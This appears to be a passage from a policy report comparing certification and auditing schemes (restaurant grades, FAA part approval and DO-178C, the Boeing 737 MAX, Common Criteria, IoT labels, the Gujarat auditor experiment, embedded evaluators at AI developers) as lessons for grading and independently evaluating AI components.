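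A warning reserved for the worst cases can influence customers directly. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, in which posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent compared with higher-scoring ones. Adding an alert only for restaurants with poor conditions and high-risk violations reduced it by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get another. This may be because inspectors became more lenient with them, as in Los Angeles, but that would not explain the effect on customers.

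### What the successes had in common

The schemes with the best results tested something close to the harm. A crash test reproduces the event that injures people and measures the forces on a dummy. A Los Angeles hygiene score is much less direct. In the early years of the grades, a restaurant lost 2 points for an unclean toilet and 5 for food at a dangerous temperature, so two restaurants with the same score could pose very different risks.

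Independence also mattered, mainly in how the testers obtained their evidence. IIHS buys most of its cars from dealers and crashes them itself. TRUSTe was separate from the websites it certified but relied heavily on what they told it. In GAO's investigation, the checks that worked were done by a firm the programme had chosen.

In the best schemes, makers of poor products could not opt out of being graded. IIHS does not need a carmaker's permission to publish a bad rating, and EU law requires a label on every refrigerator. To work, a grade also has to affect a decision the maker cares about. In Los Angeles, compulsory hygiene grades increased the revenue of restaurants with an A by thousands of dollars, whereas Proposition 65 seems to have worked mostly because makers feared lawsuits.

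Successful schemes also changed as products changed. IIHS moved its crash-test barrier to the other side of the car, and the EU reset its label scale so that the top class was empty. San Diego, by contrast, kept its scale even though almost every restaurant had an A.

Compulsory grades, public inspectors and clear labels do not guarantee less harm. Los Angeles had all three for its restaurants, with grade cards in the window, and the effect on health remains unproven. Researchers could establish the value of crash ratings because police recorded tens of thousands of serious crashes along with the make and model of each car. They could run a similar study of AI component grades only if incident reports named the component and its version.

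## How aviation and software security approve parts

Refrigerators, restaurants and cars are each graded as a whole. In aviation, regulators also approve many parts separately, before anyone fits them to an aircraft. Software buyers have tried something similar, mainly for security. Certifiers in both fields have had to decide what approval of a part means when they do not know which product will contain it.

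### Approving an aircraft part

A Technical Standard Order (TSO) is a minimum performance standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets for one type of part, such as altimeters. The FAA's *Technical Standard Order Program* (2017) explains how a manufacturer gets permission to build to one. An altimeter maker first tests its design against each requirement and usually records the results in a table called a compliance matrix. It sets up a quality system so that every altimeter matches the approved design. If the altimeter contains software, the company also lists the known faults it has not fixed, and before approval it must correct any that could affect safety.

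The company then applies by sending technical data and its own statement that the part meets the standard, as the current rule in the eCFR's *§ 21.603 Application* requires. One FAA office examines the design and can watch tests, while another examines the production system. If both are satisfied, the company may put the TSO marking on its altimeters.

The marking does not permit anyone to install the altimeter. According to the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, installation needs a separate approval against the safety requirements for a particular aircraft model. An altimeter that passes every bench test may still read wrongly if the installer connects it to a badly placed pressure port. UL's component mark has the same limit, but an airliner cannot legally carry passengers until the whole aircraft is certified.

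The part's maker must supply installation instructions and limits for that later check. The FAA also advises the maker to give installers a summary of the unfixed software faults and their effects, which serves much the same purpose as a hazard warning.

To handle updates, the FAA encourages each manufacturer to agree with it in advance on what counts as a minor change. The manufacturer can then make minor changes without further approval, but it must keep evidence that the part still meets the standard. A change that would require an almost complete new investigation is major and needs a new authorisation. An AI certifier could make a similar agreement, for instance that adding words to a recogniser's vocabulary is minor and retraining it is major. This would work less well for models, since even small changes to them can have large effects.

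### Partial credit for reused software

A company that sold the same operating system for several aircraft once had to resubmit its evidence or justify its use again for each one. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (Advisory Circular 20-148, 2004) let companies carry accepted evidence from one project to another.

For each objective in DO-178B, the aviation industry's software standard at the time, the developer claims full, partial or no credit. It also states its assumptions and lists the work left for the buyer. For example, it may assume that the buyer will use the same compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. A buyer who uses a different compiler loses the credit that depends on that assumption. Buyers normally still have to test how the component works with other software and whether it runs fast enough on their hardware.

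The FAA accepts a component only after it has approved a real product or piece of equipment containing that component. Later projects can then reuse the unchanged component without another review of its data if they stay within its limits and raise no new concerns. The acceptance letter must emphasise that acceptance in one project is not approval in another. The developer must also keep a list of every buyer and set up a way to share fault reports.

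This method would suit AI components better than a single grade. A certifier could give a speech recogniser full credit for its accuracy on drug names with a stated type of microphone, partial credit for its performance in noisy rooms, and no credit for how a scribe turns the words into a medical note. The maker of the scribe would then know which tests remained. But the developer of a free model downloaded millions of times cannot keep a list of its users, and so would struggle to warn them about a new fault.

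The circular's logic is clearer than its practical benefits. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) found that companies were still weighing the cost of the new method against uncertain savings. The FAA still lists the circular as active.

### Levels set by the consequences of failure

Aviation grades software, and the grade sets how much work the developer must do. Safety engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst plausible result determines the design assurance level, from A to E, of the software that performs the function. The table gives the usual targets for large aircraft and the number of objectives in DO-178C, the current version of the standard.

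| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target for such failures, per flight hour | Objectives for the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | Fewer than one in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | Fewer than one in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Fewer than one in 100,000 | 62 |
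| D | Minor, such as a slight inconvenience | Fewer than one in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | None on safety | None | 0 |

Higher levels also require stricter tests and more checking by people who did not write the software. Suppose a program opens a valve if the pressure is low and the pump is on. At level C, the tests must run every line of the program. At level B, they must also cover both outcomes, opening the valve and leaving it shut. At level A, they must show that the pressure reading and the pump's state can each change the outcome independently.

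The failure targets apply to whole systems, including hardware and backups, and the standard does not assign a failure rate to the software. Nobody could confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing, since that would take about three billion hours without a failure, so the standard relies on disciplined development. Airliners have an excellent safety record, but crew training, maintenance and backup systems also contribute to it, so the record cannot show how much the levels contribute.

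A component's level also depends on its use. The same speech recogniser might need no special evidence in a program that subtitles holiday videos but extensive evidence in one that records prescriptions. The FAA wants the limitations supplied with an electronic part to state its assurance levels, so an installer can tell whether the part suits the aircraft. A label for an AI component could state the most serious use its evidence supports.

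### The Boeing 737 MAX

The system depends on someone correctly judging the consequences of a failure. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on one sensor at a time, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Investigators did not trace the crashes to a coding error, so more thorough testing of the code against its requirements would probably not have prevented them.

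Boeing employees did much of the certification work. The FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme lets a manufacturer's staff check compliance on the agency's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the tail's control surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers later said they did not. Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which made it acceptable to rely on one sensor. That classification assumed pilots would react within seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to react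 and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

In 2016, a Boeing employee with delegated FAA authority raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation and faulty sensors, according to Business Jet Traveler's summary of a congressional report. The concerns did not reach the FAA or lead to an adequate change in the design.

The Department of Transportation Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the delegation programme did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which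 the committee's Democratic staff wrote, went further and blamed "regulatory capture". It argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the rules were fundamentally flawed. Crashes alone would not prove this, since no standard removes all risk, but the undisclosed test and the unreported concerns are strong evidence of a flawed process.

The Senate Commerce Committee, then under Republican leadership, found that even after the crashes, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions during the aircraft's recertification.

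Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA a say in the choice of delegated staff and prohibited managers from interfering with their work. It also restricted delegation of new safety-critical features until the FAA had reviewed the assumptions behind them. The department's online record shows two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations as still open. One is to update the rule on changed products, under which Boeing certified the MAX as a variant of an aircraft first approved in 1967. A certifier of machine-learning models could make the same mistake if it let each version inherit most of its approval from the previous one.

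A developer's own staff often know a system best, and the case does not rule out using them as inspectors. But a tester who finds a dangerous failure needs a protected way to report it outside the company, and the outside authority needs enough expertise to question the developer's assumptions.

### Learning from failures

The maker of an approved aircraft part must tell the FAA about any defect that could cause certain failures, such as a fire or a flight-control malfunction. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can also send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. Reporting to this system is voluntary, so the reports are better for revealing hazards than for measuring how common those hazards are.

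Neither arrangement guarantees a quick response. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew on the same aircraft had the same problem and landed safely, but left important symptoms out of its report. After the crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The FAA warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash happened about three months after the analysis.

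An AI authority would have an even harder job, because a hospital that finds the wrong drug listed in a patient's notes may not have kept the audio or the version number of the speech recogniser.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Under aviation's software standard, engineers are expected to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but no line of a neural network's code corresponds to "recognise a runway". The network also runs almost the same code on every picture, so one picture can exercise nearly all of it, and the coverage tests that matter so much at level A are almost meaningless. The FAA accepts in *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine-learning work, that traditional design assurance cannot make such systems safe.

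*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), recommends requiring evidence that the training data are accurate, complete and representative of the conditions in which the component will operate. It also recommends evidence of the model's performance during development, after training, and again after engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion could introduce errors. Further evidence would cover how the model fits into the component and the aircraft.

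The NASA report concentrates on networks that stop learning before they go into service. It does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of danger, which is what a certifier most needs to know. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* works through a safety argument at the most demanding level, for a system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. It includes requirements for dealing with unpredictable behaviour by the network.

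Engineers can reduce the burden on the network by adding a simple, conventional program that checks its output and takes control if the output goes outside safe limits. They can then apply the strictest tests to the simple program. An AI scribe could similarly compare each drug it transcribes with the patient's existing prescriptions and ask the doctor about any mismatch. This check would miss errors in new prescriptions, so the scribe would still need an accurate recogniser.

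European rules are further along but incomplete. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) did not list this second proposal among its recent work. EASA (2026) also took comments until August on a separate draft of technical guidance, which extends to systems that operate with little or no human supervision.

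EASA also divides AI into levels from 0 to 3, based on how much the system does without a person. A level 3 system is more autonomous than a level 1 system, but not necessarily better or better tested. Readers of an aviation certificate may therefore see one scale for the danger of failure and another for autonomy, neither of which measures quality.

The industry's own machine-learning standard, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. An older copy of EUROCAE's working group page gave December 2025 as the target for the standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) moved the target to June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December.

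The FAA plans to gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft, where failures do less damage, before requiring the assurance that passenger flights need, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The plan puts systems that keep learning in service in a separate category because they may need continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

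Aircraft parts have much tighter specifications than machine-learning models, which is a reasonable objection to the comparison with aviation. US maintenance rules allow a pressure altimeter an error of 20 feet at sea level and 130 feet at 20,000 feet. The instrument responds mainly to air pressure, and engineers can test it across its whole range in an afternoon. A speech recogniser has no such range, because its input could be any voice in any room. A certifier can set an equally precise limit on its error rate, but cannot define the recordings the limit applies to with nearly the same precision. Aviation is therefore a poor guide to how much confidence a test of a model can justify, though it is still a good example of how to divide responsibility between the makers of parts and the makers of products.

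### Independent laboratories for software

In *Certifying Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (1998), the software engineer Jeffrey Voas proposed that buyers test a component in three ways. They would first check whether it worked on the kinds of input they expected. They would then corrupt its output to see whether the rest of the product could tolerate the errors, and finally run the whole product with the real component in place. If the component proved risky, they could surround it with a "wrapper", extra code that blocks dangerous inputs or outputs.

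Deliberately corrupting a component's output is especially useful for machine learning, where some errors are inevitable. The maker of a medical scribe could replace correct drug names in the speech recogniser's output with similar ones and count how many of the wrong names reached the patient's record. A recogniser graded B might be safe enough if the product caught nearly all of them, but even one graded A might not be if the product caught none.

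Voas also argued for independent software certification laboratories, because buyers had little reason to trust a developer's account of its own work. But a laboratory that vouched for a component could face a lawsuit if the component failed, possibly in a product the laboratory had never seen. By 2000, Voas wanted laboratories to collect data from real users and certify components only for the kinds of use the data covered. With enough data, a laboratory could offer a limited warranty.

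This proposal would test components under realistic conditions, which many AI tests fail to do. It would also require people to use a component before anyone has certified it, and to let a laboratory record how they use it. General-purpose laboratories of the kind Voas imagined did not become a normal part of buying software, but some narrower schemes did operate. Sun Microsystems, for instance, had an outside laboratory check whether programs met its requirements for "100% Pure Java", meaning that they should run on any computer with Java.

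### Common Criteria

Governments had more success with security. Under Common Criteria, an international standard from the 1990s, a vendor states which security features its product has and under what conditions they should work. A licensed laboratory checks the claims, and a national body issues the certificate. Seven Evaluation Assurance Levels indicate how thorough the check is, from basic testing at level 1 to mathematical methods at level 7.

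The levels misled many buyers because, like the AI Assurance Levels, they graded how thoroughly a product was inspected rather than how secure it was. In 2002, Windows 2000 earned a certificate at level 4 with some additions. The requirements behind it were written for cooperative users and only casual attempts to break in, so the certificate was weak evidence of how safely the system would run on the open internet. Vendors also complained about cost and delay, and a new version could be on sale before the laboratory had finished evaluating the old one.

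The United States later stopped using the levels for most commercial products and set fixed requirements for each type of product, such as firewalls. Since 2014, the countries that recognise one another's certificates have generally done so only up to level 2 or for products that meet jointly agreed requirements. These changes gave buyers certificates they could compare, in place of a seven-level scale. AI certifiers would likewise choose between letting developers define what to test and setting one test for every component of the same type, such as speech recognisers.

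Common Criteria has lasted best for smart cards, the chips in passports and bank cards, which have a narrow purpose and change slowly. Even with these chips, thorough evaluations have missed serious faults. In 2017, a group led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a software library in certified chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer, generated weak encryption keys. The fault affected roughly 750,000 Estonian identity cards. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab reported another weakness in Infineon's chips, which an attacker with physical access and special equipment could exploit. The weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

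The 80 evaluations probably overlooked the same kinds of faults, so they were far less likely to find this one than 80 independent evaluations would have been. The cases also show that a mistake in a popular certified component can spread to many products, and that the certificate may discourage the makers of those products from looking for it.

A certified part can also be sound while the software around it is not. US agencies must use validated cryptographic modules, and OpenSSL, a widely used program for secure web connections, had one. The 2014 Heartbleed bug let attackers read private data from servers that ran OpenSSL. The bug was outside the validated module, so the validation remained correct even though the servers were vulnerable.

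### Security labels for connected devices

In 2020, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency introduced a label for devices such as cameras, smart locks and Wi-Fi routers. It has four levels, and each includes the requirements of those below it.

| Level | Main requirement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No shared default passwords, regular security updates, and a way to report weaknesses | Maker's declaration |
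| 2 | Secure design and development | Maker's declaration |
| 3 | No common known weaknesses in the software | Laboratory analysis of the software |
| 4 | Resistance to common attacks | Laboratory attempts to break in |

This scale mixes the quality of the device with the depth of the inspection, so a level 1 camera could be as hard to attack as a level 4 one. Still, each level gives the buyer at least as much evidence as the one below, which makes the label easier to use than the Common Criteria levels. Singapore requires level 1 for Wi-Fi routers, and the label is voluntary for most other devices. Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognise the labels, so a maker can avoid some repeated testing. Adoption of the label does not establish that labelled devices suffer fewer attacks.

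The United States chose a single mark, the voluntary US Cyber Trust Mark, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for it in March 2024. The mark is a shield with a code that shoppers can scan for details such as how long the maker will provide security updates. Accredited laboratories would test each device, and approved private administrators would decide whether it could carry the mark. The White House announced the launch in January 2025.

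The programme stalled over its administration before anyone could tell whether the mark worked. The FCC had chosen UL Solutions as lead administrator, to recommend the tests and coordinate the other administrators. In 2025 the FCC began to investigate the company's links with China, and in December UL Solutions gave up the role. At that point, nearly two years after the FCC had adopted the rules, no product on sale carried the mark. A 2025 executive order called for federal agencies to require the mark, from January 2027, on the connected consumer devices they buy. This would give manufacturers a strong reason to apply if the programme is working.

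## What happens when the inspected company pays the inspector

Most AI certifiers take their fees from the companies they certify. Environmental auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have worked the same way since 1996. A polluting plant chooses its auditor, pays the fee and receives the report, which also goes to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with that regulator to test an alternative. A lottery decided which plants got the new arrangement, so the experiment is the best available evidence on how client payment affects an inspection.

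### The Gujarat experiment

Under the old system, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study. Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements.

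The study covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, and the reform applied to 233 of them. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these 233 plants. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

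Under the usual arrangement, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. The reform cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported higher pollution for the plants assigned to them than for those that had hired them. This suggests that the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

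Pollution also fell modestly. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed group, and most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as having a plant's electricity cut off, for those far above the limit. Without those penalties, accurate reports might not have reduced pollution much.

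The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and repeat checks began together. The bonus came a year later, and Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that it helped on its own. They also expect the parts to depend on one another. A plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings, and even with checks, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency if plants still choose their auditors. The flat fee was also nearly twice the usual price, so some of the improvement may have come from paying enough for the work.

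The money in the pool was raised for the study. It is unknown whether the plants would have agreed to pay into it.

### Two certificates that outlived the facts

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of them. The mass downgrades began only in July 2007, although mortgage defaults had been rising since 2006.

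Some of this was honest error. The agencies' models allowed too little for a nationwide fall in house prices, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the fees mattered too. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by the companies and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

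Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, deceived its certifier, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell its implants across the European Union, but PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. By the time French inspectors discovered this in 2010, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants. A British government review later found that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other makes.

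TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland and argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court left damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a different case in 2021.

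The PIP case is weaker evidence against client payment than the credit ratings are. A public inspector who announced every visit and read only the documents the company provided would probably have missed the fraud too. The EU's later rules therefore changed what certifiers have to do, but not how they are paid. A regulation adopted in 2017 requires a surprise visit at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the product. A certifier of speech recognisers could similarly buy access as an ordinary customer from time to time and check that the product matches the version its maker submitted.

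### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators assess the developers and their most advanced models, not components, but their contracts show how much an inspected company can control even when it pays no fee.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it said when announcing the arrangement that the money should come from a pool or from government, and that neither source exists yet. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a harsh report could strain a business relationship unrelated to evaluation.

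The second arrangement is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the non-profit evaluator METR would have access similar to an employee's. METR is funded by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies, and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading developers, but it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

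Even narrow redactions can remove much of the important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's reasoning partly on trust.

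METR did use its freedom to disagree. In August, Anthropic published its own assessment of the risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. The table compares the terms for two of them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

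| Evaluator | Team or duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions. Apollo must confirm independently anything it learns from employees, unless OpenAI formally attests to it |
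| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests and records | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Such a right makes refusals visible, which gives the company some reason to refuse less often, though it does not recover the missing evidence.

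Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Transluce makes clear that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thought that Goodfire's role looked like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

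Gyges (2026) was harsher in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before METR's access began, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, and that the two organisations are too close socially. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic weakens the claim that it cannot be independent, but does not address the point about access.

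None of these arrangements comes close to the full Gujarat reform. METR's donors take the place of the central pool, but the company still chooses its evaluator, and no outsider routinely repeats a share of the work. The Gujarat experiment can't show whether separate funding would have helped without those other changes. An evaluator that takes no fee can still fear losing access, particularly if its reputation and donations depend on that access.

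Component certifiers face less of this pressure. Anyone can download a free name-recognition model and test it without the developer's permission, and certifiers can buy access to most commercial speech recognisers. They need the developer's cooperation mainly to examine training data or internal records. A label based only on product tests can therefore be more independent than a deeper inspection, though it covers less.

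### Who else could choose and pay

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers each pay about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Its estimate is $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would select and pay the assessors. The assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference. Such a channel might have brought one Boeing employee's concerns about the 737 MAX to the regulator.

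The fund needs compulsory contributions to work well. If five companies each paid $20 million voluntarily, one that disliked a report could leave and cut the budget by a fifth. The formula also suits only very large developers. A firm that spent $2 million on a name-recognition model would owe $1,000, and the volunteers behind a free model might owe nothing. A fund for components would probably need a flat fee for each test, plus money from large developers or government to cover widely used free models.

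Having a third party assign certifiers is the most direct way to address companies shopping for a lenient one, which economic models predict when companies can choose. But it has proved politically difficult. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would have assigned rating agencies to complex securities, but the final law replaced this with a requirement to study the idea, and issuers continued to choose their own agencies. Assignment is also harder in practice for AI, because few organisations have the skills to inspect a leading developer. Testing speech recognisers takes less specialised knowledge, so choosing at random among several competent laboratories is more realistic. Companies could still object to a particular laboratory over security or a conflict of interest, provided they were required to publish the reason.

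Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. Koivula and Tlaie would also require developers to change assessors after a set time. These measures are inexpensive, but Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and auditors still falsely reported compliance in nearly three audits in ten. Rotation does little good if each new auditor also has to please the client. Waiting periods would also shrink an already small pool of experts, since many who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them.

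Disclosing a certifier's conflicts of interest helps journalists, regulators and rival laboratories more than it helps buyers, who will rarely look up the conflicts when they see a B on a label. Gyges could criticise METR's social ties because METR had disclosed them, and readers could then judge for themselves.

### Putting an insurer's money at risk

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) objects to bills under which developers would choose and pay their own licensed verifiers. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer could assess the developer itself or hire specialists to do it, and it would lose money if the assessment was too generous. It would renew the policy each year and reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new training run.

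Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers originally backed because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. He also points to the crash tests that car insurers fund. He answers the objection that nobody has enough data to price AI risks with the examples of satellite launches and nuclear reactors, which insurers covered before either had a record of losses. Insurers can charge more for systems they know less about, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to inspect.

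An insurer has a financial incentive to prevent losses only up to the most it can be made to pay. Suppose a policy pays out no more than $1 billion. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion loss adds $1 million a year to the insurer's expected costs. The same chance of a $100 billion loss also adds only $1 million, although the expected harm is $100 million. Weil acknowledges this limit and would add public oversight for extreme risks, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and make them liable for false ones.

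Having money at stake does not guarantee good judgement. The insurer AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities before 2008, misjudged the risk, and needed a government rescue. Weil concedes that bearing risk is necessary but not sufficient for good verification, and wants insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover.

The harder problem for components is that many harms would never lead to a claim. If only one injury in 50 led to a claim, an insurer of speech recognisers would pay for about 2 per cent of the harm and have little reason to demand better tests. Insurance would work better for obvious and expensive failures, such as an agent deleting a company's files.

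### Client payment under supervision

In accounting and product testing, the inspected company normally pays the inspector, and neither field has abandoned this practice after a scandal. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and failed to stop one of the largest frauds in American history. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then created a board to inspect and fine auditors, and restricted the other services they could sell to audit clients, but companies still chose and paid their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not require it.

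In 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the board concluded that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board looks for risky ones. An opinion with too little evidence behind it may also still be right. Even so, supervision clearly does not make client-paid inspection reliable by itself, though it does make failures easier to find and punish.

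Manufacturers also pay UL for its tests. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want rigorous testing. That holds for toasters but not for AI scribes, because hospitals buy the scribes but patients bear most of the risk. So a certifier of scribes would need closer supervision than a certifier of toasters.

Repeat checks would be a fairly cheap form of supervision for software. If a full test of a recogniser costs $5,000, having a second laboratory repeat one test in five adds an average of $1,000 per product. In the earlier example of a rating agency, a 2 per cent chance of exposure made lying worthwhile for any fee above $200,000. If the repeat checks always caught an inflated grade, the chance of exposure would be 20 per cent, and lying would be worthwhile only for a fee above $2 million. The second laboratory would need its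 own recordings to catch a badly designed test as well as a false report. It would also need a clear standard for what counts as an error, which is easy enough to set for drug names but much harder for a judgement such as METR's that the risk of catastrophe was low.

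## Who would accredit the certifiers

A second laboratory that repeats one test in five will expose a bad certifier only if its own testing is good. Somebody has to judge the quality of that testing, and somebody has to be able to stop a laboratory that fails. Makers of electrical goods, medical devices and many other products already rely on such a system. Lawmakers working on AI have mostly proposed something different, and some have left the question open.

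### From the standard to the certificate

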